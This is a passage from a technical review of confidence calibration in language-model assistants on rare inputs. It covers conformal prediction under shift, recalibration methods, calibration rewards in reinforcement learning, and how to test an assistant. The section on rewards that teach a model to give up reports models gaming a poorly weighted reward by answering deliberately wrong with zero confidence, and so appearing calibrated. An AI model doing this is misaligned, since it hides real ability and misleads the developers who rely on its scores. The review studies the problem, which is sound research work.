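One solution is to remove doubtful claims from the answer, as in the methods of Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) and Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024). In a simple version, the developer splits each calibration answer into separate claims, has people mark the false ones, and records the model's highest confidence in any false claim. The conformal threshold is a high quantile of these values, and the assistant shows only claims whose confidence is above this threshold. With a 95% target, at most 5% of the filtered answers contain a false claim, on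 average.

Uncertainty makes these answers shorter instead of longer. If the threshold is 0.90 and a biography has four claims with confidences of 0.97, 0.93, 0.80 and 0.60, the reader sees only the first two. If the model is more often confidently wrong about obscure people, a single threshold will let through too many errors about them, and the average error rate won't show this. A higher threshold for obscure people would fix the problem, but it might remove almost every claim about them.

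Cherian and colleagues' method can allow for shifts in the inputs, but the developer has to specify them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider this infeasible for prompts, which can differ in too many ways to describe in advance. They instead estimate the shift from a batch of unlabelled prompts in the new domain. They use an embedding model to turn each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. They then use the classifier's output to weight the calibration cases, as Tibshirani and colleagues do.

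When the two sets of prompts are very different, the weight reserved for the new prompt can become so large that every list includes all the options. Lin and colleagues replace that weight with the largest weight of any calibration case. This keeps the lists informative but gives up the exact guarantee. Coverage can fall below the target by an amount that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two domains, and measuring that difference requires labelled answers from the new domain.

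They tested 16 open models on six-option multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with a target coverage of 90%. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several models' coverage did so on more than half. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model and helped most on the pairs where coverage had been worst, though some pairs still fell short of the target. The prediction sets grew only modestly.

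This evidence is about changes of subject, which are not the same as rarity. The method also uses one threshold for all prompts in the new domain, so an assistant that moved from general medicine to rare diseases could reach 90% coverage overall and still fall short of that on the most obscure diseases.

### Unknown mixtures of familiar groups

An assistant used by the public gets a changing mix of common and rare questions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the calibration data contain every group but that the groups' proportions in deployment are unknown. Ordinary conformal prediction sets then contain the correct answer less often than the target rate when hard groups become more common, and more often when easy groups do.

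Their method trains a classifier to estimate which group each new input comes from, then uses that estimate to choose the threshold. Suppose that at some threshold the lists have 97% coverage in a common group and 77% in a rare one, and the classifier gives a new input a 50% chance of belonging to each. The expected coverage is 87%, so the method raises the threshold until the expected coverage reaches 95%. For an input that clearly belongs to the rare group, the method uses only the calibration cases from that group.

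They prove that the guarantee holds for any mixture if the classifier's probabilities are as good as possible. It is also enough for the probabilities to be calibrated within every mixture that might occur, which is a weaker condition. So instead of calibrating the assistant on rare inputs, the developer has to calibrate the classifier on them. That may well be easier, since recognising a question about a rare disease takes less knowledge than answering it.

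When the groups are unlabelled, Wang and colleagues give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new input and discard the rest. They support this version with experiments, not a proof. For a very unusual input, even the closest calibration cases may not be very similar. Neither version covers a group that is missing from the calibration data.

### Changed settings can break the guarantee

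Coverage can also fail when the questions and the model stay the same but the settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed two settings that operators often adjust after calibration: quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, and temperature, the constant that temperature scaling adjusts.

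Lowering the temperature after calibration can shorten a model's lists without adding any information. Suppose a model gives one option 80% and the other 20% at a temperature of 1, and calibration at that temperature produced a rule to list every option with at least 10%. The list then has both options. At a temperature of 0.5, the same raw scores give about 94% and 6%, so the list has only the first option.

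The audit covered eight small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and twelve combinations of settings. The target was 90% coverage. The table shows average coverage across the models when they ran with heavy quantization at a temperature of 0.5:

| Test | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, hard exam questions | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
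| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14, sorting texts into categories | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth test, which involved choosing actions on a phone, the average loss was only a few points. The loss also varied between models. On DBpedia-14, average coverage with mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% to 94.6%, so a developer can't assume that one model's result applies to another.

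Mixing calibration cases from all twelve settings did not solve the problem, and coverage on MMLU-Pro was only 68.6%. Calibrating separately for each setting and always using the highest threshold restored coverage to the target in nearly every case, but made the lists longer. An operator can do this only for settings known in advance, and needs calibration scores for each one. Doula and Mühlhäuser did not separate common questions from rare ones, so their audit doesn't show whether coverage drops mainly on atypical inputs.

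## Training and correcting models so that confidence falls where it should

A developer who finds that an assistant is too confident on rare inputs can correct its confidence after training or change the training itself. Correction takes fewer resources because it needs only the model's existing outputs and some labelled cases.

### One temperature for every input

Temperature scaling divides the logarithms of a model's probabilities by a constant τ, the temperature, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If two options have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes the odds from 9 to 1 to their square root, 3 to 1, so the probabilities become 75% and 25%. The developer picks the τ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability given to the right answer), on held-out cases. Temperature scaling keeps the options in the same order, so it doesn't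 change accuracy.

A single temperature can't calibrate two groups that need different corrections. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to its chosen option on every two-option question. It is right 95% of the time on typical questions and 75% of the time on atypical ones, which make up a tenth of the total. The typical questions need a temperature of 1 and the atypical ones need about 2.7. The best single temperature is about 1.14, which lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 93%. That is 2 points too low on typical questions and still 18 points too high on atypical ones.

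Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each atypicality group and found that the fitted temperature was higher for more atypical groups. For the image classifier ResNet-18, using a single temperature for all inputs lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on the most atypical fifth of ImageNet photographs from 5.4% to 3.3%, but raised it on the most typical fifth from 1.7% to 3.1%.

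### Letting the correction depend on atypicality

A developer could keep a separate temperature for each group, much like separate conformal thresholds, but small groups have few labelled cases. Atypicality-Aware Recalibration (AAR), which Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose, uses a smooth function instead:

log P_new(y | x) = φ(a(x)) · log P(y | x) + S_y + constant

φ(a) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂a²

Here a(x) is the atypicality of the input, φ takes the place of 1/τ, and S_y is a fixed correction for class y. The constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The method has three parameters plus one for each class, or 1,003 for ImageNet. The developer fits them together by minimising cross-entropy on a calibration set, which takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor once the network's outputs are available.

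The smaller φ is, the more the class corrections count relative to the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model gives a common class 60% and a rare class 40%, φ is 0.5, and the rare class's correction is 0.5 higher than the common class's. The common class's log odds fall from 0.41 to 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, so the answer switches to the rare class, with a probability of 57%. Unlike temperature scaling, AAR can therefore change a model's answers.

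With AAR, ResNet-18 had an ECE of 1.6% on the most typical fifth and 1.7% on the most atypical. AAR also improved the calibration and accuracy of the language model Alpaca 7B on its three classification tasks. But it isn't always better than temperature scaling with a single temperature. For the classifier of small images whose ECE on the most atypical fifth was 37.1%, temperature scaling lowered the error to 10.5% and AAR lowered it to 10.9%.

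The gains were largest on the version of ImageNet that has few training examples for some classes. For the rarest fifth of classes, accuracy rose from 11.3% to 31.8% and ECE fell from 32.4% to 8.2%. Using a single temperature gave an ECE of 23.0% for these classes. Accuracy on the most common fifth fell from 71.6% to 62.7%, but average accuracy over all classes rose from 44% to 50%.

Some of that gain probably arose because the calibration set, like the test set, had as many examples of each rare class as of each common one. The class corrections could therefore adjust for rare classes being much more frequent than in training. If rare cases are as uncommon among an assistant's users as in its training data, its developer shouldn't expect that part of the gain.

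### The skin-condition study

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested AAR on a classifier that sorts clinical photographs into nine classes by malignancy and type of skin condition. They compared AAR, which doesn't use skin tone, with a single temperature for all photographs and with a separate temperature for each skin-tone group.

With AAR, accuracy was at least 69% in every group, while no group exceeded 63% with the other two methods. The highest ECE in any group was 7.2% with AAR, close to the lowest with the other methods, 6.2%.

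The separate temperatures may have done no better because the size of the correction a photograph needs has little to do with skin tone. The researchers suggest instead that some groups had too few calibration cases. There were 1,950 for the lightest skin tones, 1,509 for medium ones, 555 for the darkest and 131 of unknown tone. Their explanation seems less likely, because 555 cases should be enough to fit one temperature, and the separate temperatures gave almost the same results as the single one.

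It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from atypicality. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so AAR's advantage in accuracy depends on the class corrections. A fairer comparison would give the other methods class corrections too.

### Asking a language model how unusual a case is

An outside developer can't compute a(x) for a commercial assistant, but can ask the assistant to estimate it. Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, tried two prompts on medical exam questions. One asks the model to rate the typicality of the whole scenario from 0 (highly atypical) to 1 (typical), and the other asks for a rating of each symptom. They then compute

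corrected confidence = stated confidence × average of e^(A − 1)

where A is a typicality rating. If a model states 90% and rates the scenario 0.5, the corrected confidence is 90% × 0.61, or 55%. The multiplier is always between 0.37 and 1.

They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 1,272 questions from American medical licensing exams (MedQA), 2,816 from Indian entrance exams and 500 about research abstracts. The scenario prompt lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model and question set, by a little over half on average. On MedQA, GPT-3.5's ECE fell from 35.1% to 8.4%. For two small open models, ECE fell from 35.1% to 17.2% (Llama 3.1 8B) and from 38.4% to 32.4% (Qwen2.5 7B).

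These 2024 results are weak evidence that atypicality helped. The models were overconfident and the formula can only lower confidence, so almost any ratings would have reduced ECE. Qin and colleagues compared their method with other prompts and with repeated sampling, but not with multiplying every confidence score by the same constant. GPT-3.5's Brier score on MedQA was 0.262 after the correction. Its accuracy with that prompt was 51%, and if it had stated 51% confidence on every question, it would have had a better score of 0.250.

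Error-ranking AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell in nine of the twelve combinations after the correction. This suggests that the ratings did not reliably identify the doubtful answers. Qin and colleagues also found no consistent relation between GPT-3.5's typicality ratings and either its accuracy or its calibration error. The method did not always beat simpler prompts, either. It lowered GPT-4's ECE on MedQA from 13.3% to 8.5%, but asking the model to reason step by step lowered it to 6.5% and raised accuracy from 75.6% to 83.2%.

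### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase the average reward for its answers, can encourage such guessing. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, a random date gets about 0.003 on average, which is more than the 0 for "I don't know".

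The reward also ignores stated confidence, so training does nothing to keep it accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier-score term to the reward. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model states 90%, it earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.09. If it states 50%, it earns 0.75 or −0.25, for an average of 0.25.

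If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier term alone, the average reward would be −p(1 − p), and the model could get the maximum of zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

RLCR's reward is closely related to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points when t is the confidence threshold for answering. If t is drawn at random with density 2(1 − t), and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² on average and a wrong one loses q², exactly as in RLCR. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*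 that a model can't gain by misreporting its confidence under any such weighting of thresholds.

### Rewards that teach a model to give up

The weight on the Brier term matters most on hard questions. With a weight of 2, a model that reports its true chance p of being right gets an average reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. The model would then score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. If a logarithmic penalty with a weight of 1 replaces the Brier term, this happens when p is below about 65%.

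Tan and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They trained it on questions paired with source documents, and removed some documents so that the harder questions had no relevant ones.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7%, 42.5%, 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term | 63.2%, 41.8%, 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier term | 53.0%, 23.2%, 9.6% |
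| Correctness and logarithmic term | 20.2%, 6.2%, 2.0% |

With the double Brier term, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The same reward barely changed accuracy on one set of maths problems and reduced it to nearly zero on another, so a developer can't predict the loss from the formula alone. A model trained this way could look well calibrated on rare inputs because it had stopped trying to answer them.

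Rewards with the same optimum can also lead to different errors when training doesn't reach that optimum. Tan and colleagues designed some of these rewards to penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence and others to do the reverse. The trained models' confidence generally shifted in the expected direction. A developer might choose to penalise overconfidence more if rare cases are dangerous, but any resulting underconfidence would affect ordinary questions too.

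### Does the calibration carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with missing documents, then tested it on six other datasets, including two of obscure facts. They also trained it on maths problems and tested it on five other datasets. The table gives ECE on new questions from the training task and on the unfamiliar tasks.

| Method | Trained on document questions: same task, other tasks | Trained on maths: same task, other tasks |
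|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 53%, 40% | 39%, 45% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37%, 46% | 26%, 49% |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 7%, 24% | 10%, 33% |
| RLCR | 3%, 21% | 10%, 25% |

RLCR about halved calibration error on unfamiliar tasks compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, with similar accuracy. But after training on document questions, the model's calibration error was still seven times as large on unfamiliar tasks as on the training task. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

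Part of the benefit came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on unfamiliar tasks rose from 21% to 26%. Adding the analysis to the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards lowered its ECE only from 46% to 39%, so most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) prevents deliberate wrong answers by having the model answer first and training only the confidence it states afterwards. The reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, kept slightly away from 0 and 1. On trivia questions, the type used for training, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 35% to 2%. On medical exam questions it fell from 45% to 11%, but on everyday reasoning it went from 28% to 29%. AUROC improved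 on both unfamiliar tasks, from 0.51 to 0.66 on medical questions and from 0.54 to 0.64 on everyday reasoning. On everyday reasoning, the trained model's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, even though it was on average about as far off as before.

Lee and Lee (2026) reported the opposite pattern in *RL-ARC*. Their method has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. It adds penalties for high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and for a mismatch between the two confidence figures when the answer is right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on six unfamiliar tasks, where ECE was 50% with right-or-wrong rewards, 20% with RLCR and 16% with the new method. But AUROC was only 0.54 with either calibration method, close to guessing. The model had learned to be less confident in general, but its confidence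 barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The stronger Qwen3-8B did better, with an AUROC of 0.66 for RLCR and 0.69 for the new method.

A separately trained confidence estimator transferred less well to other tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.72 on maths and 0.51 on the other tasks. Lee and Lee suggest that an estimator trained on one kind of question may not generalise to others.

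These studies all trained models with at most 9 billion parameters. The tasks they treat as unfamiliar are well-known public tests, whose subjects may be common in the models' original training data. A model that learned calibration on maths could be well calibrated on trivia overall but still overconfident about the most obscure questions, and results averaged over a whole test would hide this.

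### Rewarding several diagnoses at once

Training a model to give a single best answer can make it stop mentioning rarer possibilities. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that the model gives several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. In one example, the model lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%.

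Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to list three diagnoses, using 25,000 simulated patients who each had a set of plausible diagnoses. Its lists contained an average of 0.77 right diagnoses, compared with 0.65 in three separate samples from a single-answer model trained with ordinary RLCR. The separate samples also contained only half as many distinct diagnoses. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The list also has no guaranteed coverage, unlike a conformal prediction set.

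### Why rare cases have little influence on training

A proper scoring rule gives its best average score when confidence is right for every kind of input, including rare ones. In practice, data and training time are limited, and training adjusts the same parameters for rare and common inputs. What the model learns therefore depends on how much each kind of input contributes to the average score.

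Suppose 1% of training questions are rare, and the model is overconfident by 40 points on them and by 4 points on the rest. Miscalibration adds the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy to the Brier score, so the rare questions add 0.01 × 0.40² = 0.0016 to the average, and the common ones add 0.99 × 0.04², which is also about 0.0016. Removing the 40-point error on rare questions therefore improves the average score by about as much as removing the 4-point error on common ones.

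Rare questions also give a noisy signal. In a training set of 20,000 questions, a stratum containing 1% of them has 200, so if about half the answers are right, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 3.5 points. A stratum containing 0.1% has 20 questions and a standard error of 11 points. The model's confidence on inputs that never appear in training depends entirely on how it generalises from other inputs.

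### Oversampling and separate penalties

The obvious remedy is to show the model rare cases more often. The closest test is Yuksekgonul and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers trained with and without Progressive Balancing, a strategy for training on imbalanced classes. Progressive Balancing raised accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes from 11.3% to 22.4% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 32.4% to 23.6%, but accuracy on the most common fifth fell from 71.6% to 65.3%. Adding atypicality-aware recalibration (AAR) lowered ECE on the rarest fifth to 7.8%, so balancing and recalibration can work together.

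Selecting the extra cases by answer rather than by question can distort an assistant's confidence. Adding questions about obscure court cases doesn't change how confident the assistant should be about each one. But if 3 in 100 patients with a certain headache have a tumour, and the developer includes the tumour cases ten times as often, 24% of the patients with that headache in the training data will have a tumour. Repeating a few rare questions can also lead the model to memorise their answers and become confident for a reason that doesn't apply to new questions.

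A developer could instead add a separate penalty for the confidence gap in each stratum. This remains a proposal for assistants, because none of the calibration-reward studies above tested it. Jones and colleagues used similar training, but to equalise accuracy across groups rather than to improve calibration. The penalty would be noisy, because a batch of 1,000 questions has only about ten from a stratum that makes up 1% of questions. The model could also avoid the penalty by stating the stratum's average accuracy every time, so the reward would still need a Brier term for each answer.

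Increasing only the Brier term on rare questions would be a mistake. If it counted five times as much while the reward for correctness stayed at 1, a model that honestly reported its chance p of being right would receive an average reward of p(5p − 4). This is negative when p is below 80%, so the model would do better to give up on those questions. Multiplying the whole reward by five avoids this problem and has the same average effect as oversampling rare questions.

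### Atypicality signals and retrieval

AAR is the best-tested way to give a system an atypicality signal, though it has been tested mostly on image classifiers. Qin and colleagues tested self-ratings on language models, with the weaknesses described above. Another approach, so far only proposed, is to put an atypicality estimate in the prompt during reinforcement learning so that the model can learn how much to rely on it.

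Any such signal fails when the estimate misses what is unusual about an input, as it did for new subtypes of familiar categories. AAR's quadratic function may also fail on inputs more atypical than any in the calibration set. If c₂ is positive, φ eventually rises, and the most extreme inputs get high confidence again. If c₂ is negative, φ eventually falls below zero and reverses the model's ranking of the answers. A developer can prevent both by capping a(x) at its highest value in the calibration set, but the calibration data don't show whether the correction at that cap is large enough for more extreme inputs.

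Retrieval addresses the cause more directly, but the model still has to detect when the search has failed. Damani and colleagues partly tested this skill in their training, where a third of the questions came with both relevant documents and the rest lacked one or both. The model's ECE of 3% over this mixture suggests that a small model can learn to base its confidence on the documents it has. The test didn't separate common subjects from rare ones, so it is still unknown whether combining retrieval with calibration training would close the gap on rare questions.

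## How to test an assistant

After correcting an assistant's confidence, a developer still has to check whether that confidence falls by the right amount on atypical inputs. The check requires questions with known answers, sorted by how atypical they are. For example, a tester who wants to know how far to trust an assistant on obscure decisions of the US courts of appeals could sort the cases by how rarely later judgments cite them.

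### The procedure

1. Choose a measure of atypicality and define the strata before asking any questions. One stratum could be the most-cited tenth of cases, and another the cases that no later judgment cites.
2. Write questions in the same format for every stratum, such as who wrote the opinion, and check each answer against court records.
3. Ask each question in a new conversation. Require an answer and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is correct.
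4. Ask again in another new conversation, this time allowing the assistant to withhold its answer, and record whether it does.
5. Calculate accuracy, mean confidence, the confidence gap and error-ranking AUROC for each stratum. Plot accuracy and mean confidence against atypicality on the same axes.
6. Compare the fall in confidence between strata with the fall in accuracy.
7. Repeat the comparison on common and obscure questions that the assistant answers about equally well.

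Fixing the strata in advance matters because a tester who tries enough ways of dividing the cases can find almost any gap. The measure of typicality should preferably not come from the model being tested. Perplexity would give each assistant different strata, and a distance in a model's internal features can miss what is unusual about an input. Jiang and colleagues used the prevalence classes of Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, which are the same for every model.

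Cases with no value for the chosen measure need a group of their own. Orphanet had a documented prevalence for only 372 of the 780 diseases in that study. Counting the others as less rare would have lowered the models' accuracy in the less rare group from about 40% to 19% and hidden much of the drop in accuracy on ultra-rare diseases.

The measure of atypicality should also depend on the question, not its correct answer. For example, sorting patients by their final diagnosis exaggerates overconfidence on rare diseases.

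Steps 3 and 4 use separate conversations because the option to withhold an answer can change the assistant's confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that when the prompt stated a threshold for answering, GPT-4o's token probabilities already reflected it.

### Three invented assistants

Suppose three assistants give the same answers to 800 questions about well-known cases and 800 about obscure ones. Each set has an easier half and a harder half. The table shows their accuracy and each assistant's stated confidence.

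| | Accuracy | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known cases, easier half | 95% | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Well-known cases, harder half | 85% | 88% | 85% | 85% |
| Obscure cases, easier half | 80% | 83% | 90% | 25% |
| Obscure cases, harder half | 30% | 33% | 80% | 25% |

Assistant A follows accuracy but is always 3 points too high. B barely reacts to obscure cases, and C hedges on all of them. Now suppose that one in ten of the users' questions is about an obscure case, and weight the overall scores to match:

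| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all questions | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| AUROC, all questions | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Brier score, all questions | 0.098 | 0.110 | 0.113 |
| Confidence gap, well-known cases | +3 points | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence gap, obscure cases | +3 points | +30 points | −30 points |
| Fall in confidence, when accuracy falls 35 points | 35 points | 5 points | 65 points |
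| AUROC, obscure cases | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Overall ECE is the same for all three, because being off by 3 points on every question gives the same average as being off by 30 points on a tenth of them. Overall AUROC is also nearly the same. A has the best Brier score, but B and C score almost the same as each other despite having opposite faults. Even ECE on the obscure cases alone would be 30% for both B and C, because it measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction.

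The confidence gap distinguishes A, B and C. On a plot, A's confidence stays just above its accuracy, B's confidence stays almost flat while its accuracy drops, and C's confidence falls far below its accuracy.

AUROC on the obscure cases measures how well an assistant's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which the gap doesn't show. B's confidence ranks its answers as well as A's does, so recalibration on obscure cases could fix B's overconfidence. C states the same confidence every time. Recalibration could raise that number to 55%, but a user still couldn't tell the easier half of the questions from the harder half. If each assistant answers only when its confidence is at least 80%, A answers half of the obscure questions and is right on 80% of those. B answers all the obscure questions and is right on 55%, and C answers none.

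A tester needs to report the gap between confidence and accuracy on both typical and atypical inputs, as well as how much confidence falls from one to the other. If an assistant is 20 points overconfident on both, its confidence falls by exactly as much as its accuracy, so the fall alone doesn't reveal the overconfidence.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in their test. One kind asked for facts that a model had almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these questions, strong models tended to give their confidence as 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right considerably more often.

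### Matching questions on difficulty

The harder half of the well-known questions and the easier half of the obscure ones have similar accuracy, 85% and 80%. From the first group to the second, A's confidence falls by 5 points, as it should, because accuracy falls by the same amount. B's rises by 5 points and C's falls by 60, so obscurity affects their confidence in a way that difficulty doesn't explain. Matching on image corruption served the same purpose for the classifiers of Su and colleagues.

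A tester doesn't know in advance which questions are easy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* measured difficulty by asking GPT-4o each question 20 times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and counting how often it was right. A tester could do the same with the assistant, then match obscure questions to common ones that it gets right about as often.

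The tester should then measure accuracy and confidence in fresh runs. If the assistant got an obscure question right in eight runs out of ten, it may have been partly lucky. Such luck is more common among the matched obscure questions because most obscure questions score lower. If the tester reuses the original runs, accuracy on the obscure questions will look too high and overconfidence too small.

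### How many questions

For n independent questions with accuracy p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is widest when p is 50%, and keeping it to 5 points then requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 questions. A plot with five strata would need that many in each, or 1,925 checked answers in total.

The difference between two strata includes the sampling error of both, so estimating it to within 5 points takes about 769 questions in each. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, a tester needs about 1,570 in each. The invented assistants differ by far more than 5 points, and with 800 questions in each stratum, the margin of error on the 35-point fall in accuracy is only about 4 points.

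The precision of an AUROC estimate depends on the numbers of right and wrong answers. With 385 questions and an AUROC of 0.7, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.05 if half the answers are wrong and 0.08 if a tenth are. The estimate can therefore be least precise in the stratum where the assistant does best.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Four questions about one court case are not, because an assistant that has never encountered the case will probably get all four wrong. Jiang and colleagues had the same problem with patients who shared a disease. They estimated that their ultra-rare sample, with 207 diagnoses, was equivalent to 268 to 322 independent cases, about a third of its actual size. With that much clustering, a stratum that needs 385 independent questions would need more than 1,100 clustered ones.

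### Why certification can take 26,600 cases

A hospital might want proof that, when a diagnostic system answers for 10% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, at least 80% of those answers are right. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the test would need about 26,600 patients with such diseases, if the hospital accepts a 10% risk of certifying a system that misses the target.

Only answered cases count towards the proof, so 26,600 patients provide 2,660 useful cases. The proof probably needs that many because the retriever was right in 81.0% of the cases it answered, only one point above the target. To show that accuracy is above 80% with a 10% risk of error, the standard error has to be below about 0.8 points. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), so this takes about 2,600 answered cases. Certifying 70% accuracy would take only about 50 answered cases, and 60% would take about 20.

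Before collecting any cases, a tester should check that the target is below the ceiling on selective accuracy.

A large sample doesn't solve the problem of diseases that are missing from it. When a certification method that accounts for clustering was tested on diseases left out of the calibration data, it exceeded the error rate it was meant to guarantee in 11% to 44% of trials, depending on the setting.

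### Why the test needs labelled answers

Jiang and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, choose between two confidence signals by looking only at the scores. The developer generally has to check answers too, which is the most laborious part of the test. The proof concerns a system that scores a list of candidates, where the signals are the top score and the margin between the top two.

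Let U and V be independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The top candidate scores U and the second scores U − V, so the top score is U and the margin is V. Now imagine two worlds with exactly these scores. In world 1, the top candidate is right whenever V is above ½. In world 2, it is right whenever U is above ½. The system answers half the cases, chosen by one signal or the other:

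| | Accuracy when it answers the half with the largest margins | Accuracy when it answers the half with the highest top scores |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 100% | 50% |
| World 2 | 50% | 100% |

The scores have the same distribution in both worlds, and overall accuracy is 50% in both. Any calculation that uses only the unlabelled scores must therefore lead to the same choice of signal in both, and that choice will be wrong in one of them. The same construction works for any two signals that can vary independently, such as stated confidence and agreement between samples.

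The proof applies to a developer who has only the scores a system returns. It doesn't rule out methods that use other information, such as the text of the questions or knowledge of how the system computes its scores. LIRICAL, a diagnostic tool, reports the same ranking as likelihood ratios and as probabilities. The margin was a slightly better signal than the top score with likelihood ratios, but a much worse one with probabilities.

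### Stated confidence that changes with the prompt

The script that extracts the confidence number from each response can fail. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models with five versions of each prompt. With one version, their script could read a confidence number in fewer than 5% of Mistral-7B's responses on three classification tasks. With some other versions, it could read one in every response. Averaging over versions would have made the problem look moderate with every version, so a tester should report the share of readable responses for each stratum and each prompt.

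The script that marks the answers can also make mistakes. When the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, five models' average accuracy on a science exam seemed to fall from 80% to 14% because the script took the first character of each response as the answer. Extracting the answers correctly from the same responses recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. If an assistant writes longer introductions before answering unusual questions, a script like this would show a false drop in accuracy on those questions.

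A tester who uses token probabilities has to decide whether to rescale the probabilities of the valid options to sum to one. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 15 percentage points.

The wording of a request also affects confidence numbers that a script can read. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request for confidence made stated confidence less stable than rewording the request for an answer did, and that stated confidence was less stable in smaller models. A tester can choose two or three wordings in advance and report the results for each.

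The tester also needs a rule for scoring refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. But most refusals to recall words from books were about copyright, not confidence. On questions without fixed options, the tester can report refusals and their reasons separately in each stratum.

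### Confidence during a conversation

The procedure starts a new conversation for every question because confidence can change after the first answer. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B trivia questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. The ECE of its stated confidence rose from 22% on the first answer to 42% on the second.

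Even neutral follow-up questions may change a model's confidence. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models to elaborate on their answers over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 3 points on average, mostly on open-ended questions, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. The study used only 15 questions per model, so it is weak evidence about any of them.

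Different measures of confidence can also move in different directions. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found that when a user kept asking Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, the model's stated confidence fell although its accuracy stayed flat. In the same conversations, the probability the model assigned to the text of its answer often rose, and the probability it assigned to that answer being true barely changed. Tests of long conversations should therefore use one measure throughout and report each turn separately.

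### Published questions and hidden subgroups

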